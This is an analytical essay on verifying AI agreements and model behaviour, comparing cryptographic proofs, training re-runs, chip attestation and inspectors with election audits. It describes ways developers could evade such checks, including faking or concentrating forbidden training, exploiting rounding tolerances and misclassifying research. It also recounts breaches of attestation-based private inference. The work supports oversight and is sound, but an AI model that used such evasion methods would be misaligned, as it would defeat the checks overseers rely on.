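FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. Sable handled 16,384 but ran out of GPU memory at 32,000. The work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the number of tokens, and the best commercial models routinely work with hundreds of thousands. Developers rarely publish the size of these models, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much computation a proof would take.

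Overhead is a problem even for short requests. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own software takes to produce the text, and about 90 times as long as a faster standard program.

A company could prove a random sample of its answers instead. If proving an answer costs 72 times as much as producing it, proving one answer in 100 would add 72 per cent to the company's computing bill, and proving one in 1,000 would add about 7 per cent. The company would have to record every answer before learning which ones to prove. Sampling could expose a company that regularly substituted a cheaper model, but a customer with one important question would probably get no proof.

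The model also has to change slightly. GPUs round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them, so the same model can produce different text from the same prompt. A proof needs one exact result, so both systems replace the usual arithmetic with whole numbers. Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original at only 86 per cent of positions, but there are often several reasonable next words, so a different choice can be just as good. Two other models lost no more than 1.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Even so, a company would have to offer customers the whole-number version, because the proof does not cover the original.

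People must also trust the program that checks the proof. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol sound and to write a slow reference checker. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

Checks that need less computation provide less certainty. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a path through the network for the customer to check. Checking the path takes about 12 milliseconds, but a single check could miss a small change elsewhere in the network.

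### Re-running part of the training

A proof about a model's answer doesn't show how the developer trained the model. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors could enforce rules on large training runs by re-running parts of them. A year later, the ZkAudit system used zero-knowledge proofs to check the training of small models without revealing the models.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a recent version of re-running. The developer divides the training run into segments and records the weights at the start and end of each, and the data used. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer publishes a commitment to these records. A random number generated afterwards, such as one from the next block of a blockchain, determines which segments the verifier checks. For each of these, the verifier loads the starting weights, repeats the training and compares the resulting weights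 with the recorded ending weights.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer faked 50 of them to save money. If the verifier draws 60 at random, the chance that none of the 60 is fake is

950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941 ≈ 0.04

The verifier therefore has about a 96 per cent chance of catching the fraud by repeating 6 per cent of the training. As in a ballot-comparison audit, the number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of false records. If the same run had 10,000 shorter segments and 5 per cent were fake, 60 checks would give nearly the same chance of catching the fraud while repeating only 0.6 per cent of the training, though the developer would have to save more records.

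Sampling is much less likely to catch a small change. A developer could try to fit all the forbidden training into one segment. The verifier would have a 6 per cent chance of drawing that segment if the training run were divided into 1,000 segments, and a 0.6 per cent chance if it were divided into 10,000. *SciCheck* also uses statistical tests that might detect a sudden jump in the weights, but a developer could try to make the change gradual enough to pass them.

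When another GPU repeats an honestly trained segment, it rarely produces exactly the recorded weights, because of rounding. The verifier therefore has to allow a small difference, which a cheat could try to exploit. *SciCheck* compares the difference with how far the weights moved during the segment. *OVIG* (2026), a similar method, has a committee's computer repeat selected intervals while keeping everything except the hardware the same.

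The verifier also sees real weights and training data, which a company would be reluctant to show a competitor or a foreign government. *Training Witnesses* (2026) combines re-running with attestation. Its verifier first checks that known software signed the record of the run, then repeats a random sample of the updates. The signatures cover the updates that the sample misses, if the chips are trustworthy.

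Zero-knowledge proofs could hide the weights and data completely, but they are far too slow for a whole training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes about 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for 512 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one prover would need about 8,000 years for a trillion tokens of training. Developers could prove a random sample instead, but this could miss small changes, just as re-running a sample could.

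### Chips that vouch for their software

In remote attestation, a chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Before sending a prompt, a customer compares this fingerprint with one computed from published code. If the two match, and the code deletes every prompt after answering, the customer has evidence that the company keeps no copy. Unlike a proof, attestation doesn't require the company to change how it computes each answer.

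But the customer has to trust the hardware. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's white paper on its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection the chip offers. Researchers have published physical attacks that broke attestation on some chips.

Attestation is the only one of the three technical methods with paying customers. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes several small companies, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, that use it to sell private access to AI models. Providers using attestation handle at most 0.5 per cent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens a day that go through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI companies. Anthropic published a design for private inference in 2025, calling it "just a sketch", and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing private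 inference.

That month, OpenRouter disconnected Phala and two other providers after a researcher found that someone had misused secrets planted in prompts. Phala's breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, attackers exploited a flaw in the approved software. Attestation doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because it confirms which code a server is running but not whether that code is safe.

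Someone therefore has to examine the code, but few people do. Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind these services, done in 2025, and no bug bounty covering them. Volunteers do most of the reviewing. Four of their reviews, including one of Miller's own, missed the same serious flaw in Venice's encryption.

Governments also want to know where chips are, because the United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA plans to check the location of chips at cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. The method, which is accurate to about 20 miles at best, could show that a chip had moved to another country, but not what it was computing.

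### The lattice results of November 2026

Every cryptographic check assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on problems involving module lattices, which are regular grids in many dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, had based two of its main defences against quantum computers on these problems: ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

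CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the attack matters because of how the number of steps it takes grows with the size of the problem. Suppose one attack takes 2^n steps and another takes n^(log₂ n), where n measures the size of the problem. At n = 256, they take 2^256 and 2^64 steps. Doubling n raises these to 2^512 and 2^81, so making the problem bigger gives far less protection against the second attack. Anthropic's algorithm is of the second type.

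However, the new attack is much less effective than older ones at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 operations to break even the smallest versions of the two standards, and it would have to run on a large quantum computer that nobody has. Ryan (2026) agrees in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the work does not break lattice-based cryptography.

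The results do not affect FlashProve or Sable, which rely on hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of data. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects this design to withstand quantum computers. zkLLM doesn't use lattices either. It relies on elliptic curves, as the signatures that chips use for attestation usually do, and elliptic curves are as vulnerable to Shor's algorithm as the encryption in Helios. The results are more relevant to proof systems built from module lattices, which cryptographers have developed as another defence against quantum computers. Anthropic found no better attack on less regular lattices and gave new theoretical support for their security.

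Officials and companies responded by urging people to keep upgrading to encryption that resists quantum computers. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the National Security Agency in calling for a fast move. CIRG gave the same advice, because a quantum computer could break older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also recommended combining methods that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one method.

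CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It also mentions another recent attack, on structured lattices, that needs no quantum computer and is slightly faster than people had thought possible. Neither attack is practical, but both show that an assumption can weaken within weeks. An AI agreement meant to last for decades would need a way to replace its proof system without renegotiating the whole agreement.

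### People with access

Human evaluators can answer questions that no one has turned into a calculation, such as whether a model would help a novice make a weapon or whether a company's account of an accident is right. Since 2024, government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Private organisations such as METR, an American nonprofit, do similar work.

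Evaluators often depend on the company they are examining. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of model access METR used in its inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An evaluator that can't afford to work without a company's help may find it harder to criticise that company, although the payment doesn't show that METR's conclusion was biased. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Certification could help the public judge an evaluator's competence, but it would not by itself fund the evaluator's work.

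An evaluator also can't normally tell whether the company later serves customers the same model. The company could commit to the weights before the evaluation and afterwards use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its public answers came from those weights. Proofs and evaluators therefore work better together, since a proof only shows which model produced an answer and an evaluator still has to find out what that model can do.

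### What proposals for AI agreements recommend

Countries that agreed to limit AI would have to detect secret training as well as check what each side declared. A proof that one training run obeyed the rules is of little use if a second run is taking place elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips. A government would declare what its chips were doing, and inspectors would try to confirm that the declared work used all the available computing power.

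Another report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), puts much more weight on people. It rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. It also suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a secret model and report only the result, but says this depends on further progress in AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) examines two ways to make confidential computing verifiable and argues that investing now could widen the political options later.

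More recent designs mostly treat zero-knowledge proofs as a later upgrade. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes devices on a data centre's network that support commitments to the work its computers do. Inspectors can later demand a random part of the underlying records. Computers in a secure room then use those records to repeat the work, and release only an agreed summary. For now, the design relies on repeated computation and physical monitoring, which zero-knowledge proofs would replace if they became practical.

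Researchers also disagree about which activity to check first. One option is to confirm that data centres only run approved models and do no training, which is technically easier than checking training itself and could support a pause. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that this work is useful but warns against putting most resources into it. Checking training would allow an agreement to permit some training within limits, which countries may find much easier to accept than a complete ban.

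None of these systems is ready for a treaty. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed proofs, attestation and re-running at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on the technology. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that countries that wanted to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better technical checks would let them turn the data centres back on for permitted work.

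## Whether the election record carries over to AI

Most public elections have been run without cryptographic proofs, which might suggest that AI agreements will be too. Nobody appears to have published that argument or compared how far the two fields have adopted cryptography, so the argument and the judgements on it below are inferences from the election cases, except where a named author makes the point.

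The nearest precedent is *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), which lists vote counting, loan approvals and tax audits among the decisions that computers now make. It proposes that an agency declare its decision rule in advance, then use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that it applied the same rule to everyone. It also shows how to redesign the American visa lottery this way. The paper explains what the tools could do but not why election officials had rarely used them. Nobody has made or answered the argument from the election record to AI, although a dispute in 2026 about human inspectors covers some of the same ground.

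### The argument from history

1. Cryptographic verification was technically ready for elections.
2. Public elections made little use of it.
3. The causes were general, not peculiar to voting.
4. AI verification shares those causes.
5. So AI verification will make little use of cryptography too.

It is only partly true that cryptographic voting was ready for use. Helios and Scantegrity II both worked in binding elections in 2009. But in 2019 researchers found serious flaws in the cryptographic proofs used in Switzerland's voting system, and the United States still has no procedure for certifying a voting system that relies on cryptography. If cryptographic voting was never quite ready, we can infer less from its slow spread about how a technology that is ready would be adopted.

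American polling places have made little use of cryptographic verification, but the same is not true of online voting in Switzerland and Estonia. A prediction about AI therefore depends on which of these cases AI resembles.

The weakest premises in the argument from elections to AI are that the causes that held cryptography back in elections were general and that AI shares them. People already accept cryptography on the web, where a browser checks a digital signature whenever it opens a secure website, without any effort from the user. The obstacles in elections must therefore have depended on who had to do the checking, who paid for it and what alternatives were available, all of which may be different for AI.

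Political resistance may be an obstacle to verification in any field. Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both work on nuclear policy, looked for lessons from arms control. According to Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, the main obstacles to checking nuclear agreements have been political, and the same is likely to be true of AI. Governments that don't want an agreement won't use cryptographic proofs, however good, or admit inspectors, so political resistance is no reason to expect inspectors to be more popular than cryptography.

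Even if each of the four premises is 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true is only 41 per cent (0.8⁴). The conclusion could still be right for another reason, such as the amount of computation the proofs require.

### A few experts instead of millions of voters

The difficulty of explaining cryptographic proofs matters much less for AI agreements than for elections. Germany's constitutional court required that ordinary citizens be able to check an election, whereas an AI agreement would need only a few expert inspectors. The United States and China could each employ cryptographers to write their own checking programs. Political leaders would have to take their experts' word for the result, as they already do with nuclear treaties.

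A treaty or contract could also require inspectors to check every proof, whereas verifiable elections rely on the small share of voters who choose to challenge.

AI verification has no exact counterpart to the check that voters often skip, which is confirming that a machine encrypted the right vote. No program can confirm this on its own, because only the voter knows which candidate she meant to choose. With AI, the prompt and the committed model are already data, so a customer's program could automatically check the proof attached to every answer and reject any answer that fails.

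People still have to examine the checking software, and they may not bother. Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind private AI services. A treaty could fund this work, but customers of an AI service may neglect it, just as voters neglect to check their receipts.

Losing a key is also usually less serious in AI verification than in elections. Lost keys made the ballots in the IACR and Basel elections unreadable, but an inspector can check a zero-knowledge proof without a secret key. If a company lost the secret numbers used in its commitment, it could commit to the model again and carry on, although it might no longer be able to prove anything about earlier answers.

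However, a company might lose records on purpose. If records disappeared for a week that inspectors had selected, the inspectors would have trouble telling an accident from a cover-up, as investigators in Basel have. An agreement could borrow a rule from MERGE, the research design for soldiers' votes, which makes a pessimistic assumption about any paper ballot that fails to arrive. Inspectors could likewise treat missing records as a failed check.

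### An alarm still needs a remedy

According to *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018), officials using some voting systems can detect an error but have to repeat the vote to correct it. A system with strong software independence lets them correct the error from the evidence they already have.

Some failures in AI are just as easy to repair. If the proof for an answer fails, the company can run the model again. But if inspectors discover that a company has trained a forbidden model, the model already exists, and the company could have hidden copies anywhere. Even Llama 4's weights would fit on a portable drive.

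Alarms can also be false. *SOBA* (2011), a proposal for election audits, compares this to a broken seal on a package, which shows that somebody opened it but not that they changed the contents. Suppose inspectors re-run 10,000 pieces of training a day, and rounding differences between chips push one in 100,000 past the permitted limit even when nobody has cheated. The inspectors would face a false alarm every ten days on average, and would need a routine way to clear these without dismissing real cheating as a rounding difference.

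American counties can take an election dispute to court, but no court has authority over both the United States and China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Each side could use the channel to ask for an explanation, but nobody on it could rule that the other side had cheated. In Venezuela, good evidence did not put the winner in office because no authority there would act on it. AI agreements have the same lack of a remedy, and it may be a worse problem for them than for elections.

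### Who would want the proofs, and who would build them

Vendors had little reason to build STAR-Vote because few customers wanted cryptography. AI companies have a stronger reason not to adopt cryptographic verification, because proving an answer with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it. A voter's browser can prepare a Helios ballot in a few seconds.

Some of the companies that inspectors would examine, however, are asking for better tools. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to help develop ways to slow AI development deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Endorsing a tool takes less effort than running it, so the endorsements may not lead to much use. It took a legal requirement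 to give Swiss Post a reason to build a verifiable voting system, and an AI treaty could create demand for verification tools in the same way.

Anthropic, which built FlashProve with university cryptographers, suggests that such proofs could help verify that companies obey requirements to slow down. A company that might face inspection is therefore writing software that inspectors might use. This is a risk because the company's proofs could be flawed, as Scytl's were in Switzerland. A rival government would be unwise to rely on such software until its own experts had examined it and written a separate checker.

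That work would also need repeating. Every Helios election uses a proof that the encrypted ballots add up to the announced total, so experts can study the same proof for years. A proof about an AI model has to follow the model's design, so when developers change the design, programmers may have to change the proof software, which experts would then have to review again. Microsoft and its partners already feared that slow reviews would hold up improvements to ElectionGuard, and AI models change much faster than elections do.

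Proofs may also fail to address people's main concern, an objection that applies to AI in almost the same way as to elections. After Texas audited its November 2026 Senate race, one prominent critic demanded an investigation into voters' eligibility, which no ballot count can establish. A government that signs an AI agreement will worry most about secret training somewhere else, which even a perfect proof about a declared model cannot rule out. Harack lists the heavier burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

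### Human inspectors or inspectable code

Sending inspectors is a familiar alternative to cryptography for AI agreements, as paper was in polling places. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which one side can demand when it suspects a violation. Only three include re-running declared work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, with the strongest precedent of any method. However, inspection takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors who stay on site would reduce this problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points to the American nuclear regulator, which stations full-time inspectors at power plants.

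The essay in AI Frontiers takes this furthest. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, enter data centres and read code, messages and experiment logs, but not change anything. The plan needs no new technology, and its supporters compare it to the Russian and American inspectors who counted each other's warheads by hand. Sceptics of a slowdown argue that countries would refuse monitoring that might leak trade secrets. The plan's supporters answer that states can already steal such secrets easily through hacking or bribery.

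Harack takes the opposite view of human inspectors, because they may remember anything they see. Both sides can instead read a program in advance and confirm that it will report only the agreed result. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, running jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation.

That demonstration relies on secure hardware, and Harack doubts that today's hardware would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. He suggests that chips could instead produce cryptographic commitments to their work, which both sides would later check in a neutral data centre. Inspectors also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a company that saw the questions could train its model to pass.

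Supporters of whole-lab inspection are right that it could start sooner. Their answer about secrets is less convincing, because a government that has lost some secrets still has reason to guard the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that, in some futures, details of a country's AI work could be as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons.

The need to keep models secret is the best reason to expect cryptography to do better in AI than in elections. Anyone at a recount can look at a paper ballot because it carries no name, but AI companies can't let rivals look at their models' weights. Cryptography doesn't fully solve this problem yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that several earlier proof systems did not hide a model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which companies also guard closely.

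Inspectors could also use proofs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes an AI system that reads a company's code and reports only possible violations. Inspectors would have trouble confirming that the right review took place every time. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the agreed model had read the agreed code, although FlashProve's 1,024-token limit would allow only a short file. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat human oversight, proofs and technical infrastructure as complementary. Their group includes American and Chinese researchers, so the idea has at least some support in both countries.

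### What would be the AI equivalent of a paper audit?

An AI agreement could also copy the risk-limiting audits that many American states chose for checking their ballot scanners. This table is an attempt to match the parts of such an audit with possible counterparts in AI.

| Paper audit | Possible AI counterpart | Where the likeness breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Paper ballot that the voter has read | Saved weights, data and logs, with fingerprints recorded by an outside device | The company produces the records, and nobody can simply read them |
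| List of every batch of ballots | List of every chip and the work it did | There may be chips that nobody declared |
| Dice choose the ballots | A public draw chooses the jobs | Very little difference |
| Workers read each ballot | Inspectors supervise a computer that repeats the job, then decide whether the rules allowed it | People can disagree about what the rules allow |
| Full hand count | Repeating all the declared work | It could take as much computing as the original work, and would still miss undeclared work |

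A company's own logs are not enough to verify what it ran, just as rereading a paperless voting machine's memory is not enough for a recount. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that fingerprints and time-stamps all the data entering and leaving a data centre. A company that later invented a harmless job could not produce data to match the recorded fingerprints. Inspectors would still need other methods to establish whether the declared job was allowed.

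Another independent record is the electric current that chips draw. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements on an NVIDIA chip and explores whether sensors can check a company's account of what the chip was doing. The check requires a baseline of the current drawn during permitted work, and it is less reliable if that baseline is incomplete or dishonest. Election officials face a similar risk if they rely on the scanner for the number of ballots.

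These records help only against particular kinds of cheating. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023) stresses that a voting system can be called software-independent only in relation to a stated set of audits. Similarly, whether a data centre counts as verified depends on which checks are used. Fingerprints and re-running might expose a company that swapped its training data, but not one that had a second, undeclared data centre.

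*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the closest existing proposal to an audit of paper ballots. Each AI company would log all its computing and separate work that makes models more capable from work that doesn't. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as harmless. Projects that used more computing would be more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would verify the report.

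Suppose a company disguises forbidden research as harmless, and that research makes up 10 per cent of the supposedly harmless computing. The chance that 30 random draws all miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If the research makes up only 1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. But an election normally gets one audit, while a company publishes a new report every two weeks. At 30 draws per report, there would be 780 draws in a year, and the chance that they all miss the same 1 per cent would be about 0.04 per cent.

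This calculation assumes that the forbidden research is in the log and that the auditor recognises it. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies that break these assumptions by using outside computing or misclassifying research. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million chips, that would be 60,000 chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues more broadly that companies could evade almost any limit on AI research by moving the work to computing that nobody monitors effectively.

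Classifying AI research is harder than reading a ballot. Election workers sometimes argue over a stray mark, but most votes are clear. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't precisely define research that makes models more capable. Kroll and colleagues warned computer scientists that lawmakers often leave rules vague, sometimes because they can't agree on the details. Vague rules favour human auditors over cryptography, because an auditor can discuss an unclear case with the company, while a zero-knowledge proof needs an exact rule in advance.

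Auditors would also need much more access than they have now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that withstand deception. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the highest levels are not yet feasible.

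An AI agreement also has no equivalent of an election's margin, which determines the sample size, so negotiators would have to decide how much hidden computing they could tolerate. If they chose 0.5 per cent of the declared total, auditors would need about 600 random draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Nuclear inspectors already use a threshold, since they aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of material in time. But the amount of material needed for a bomb changes little, whereas developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing. Negotiators would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, and auditors would need larger samples each time.
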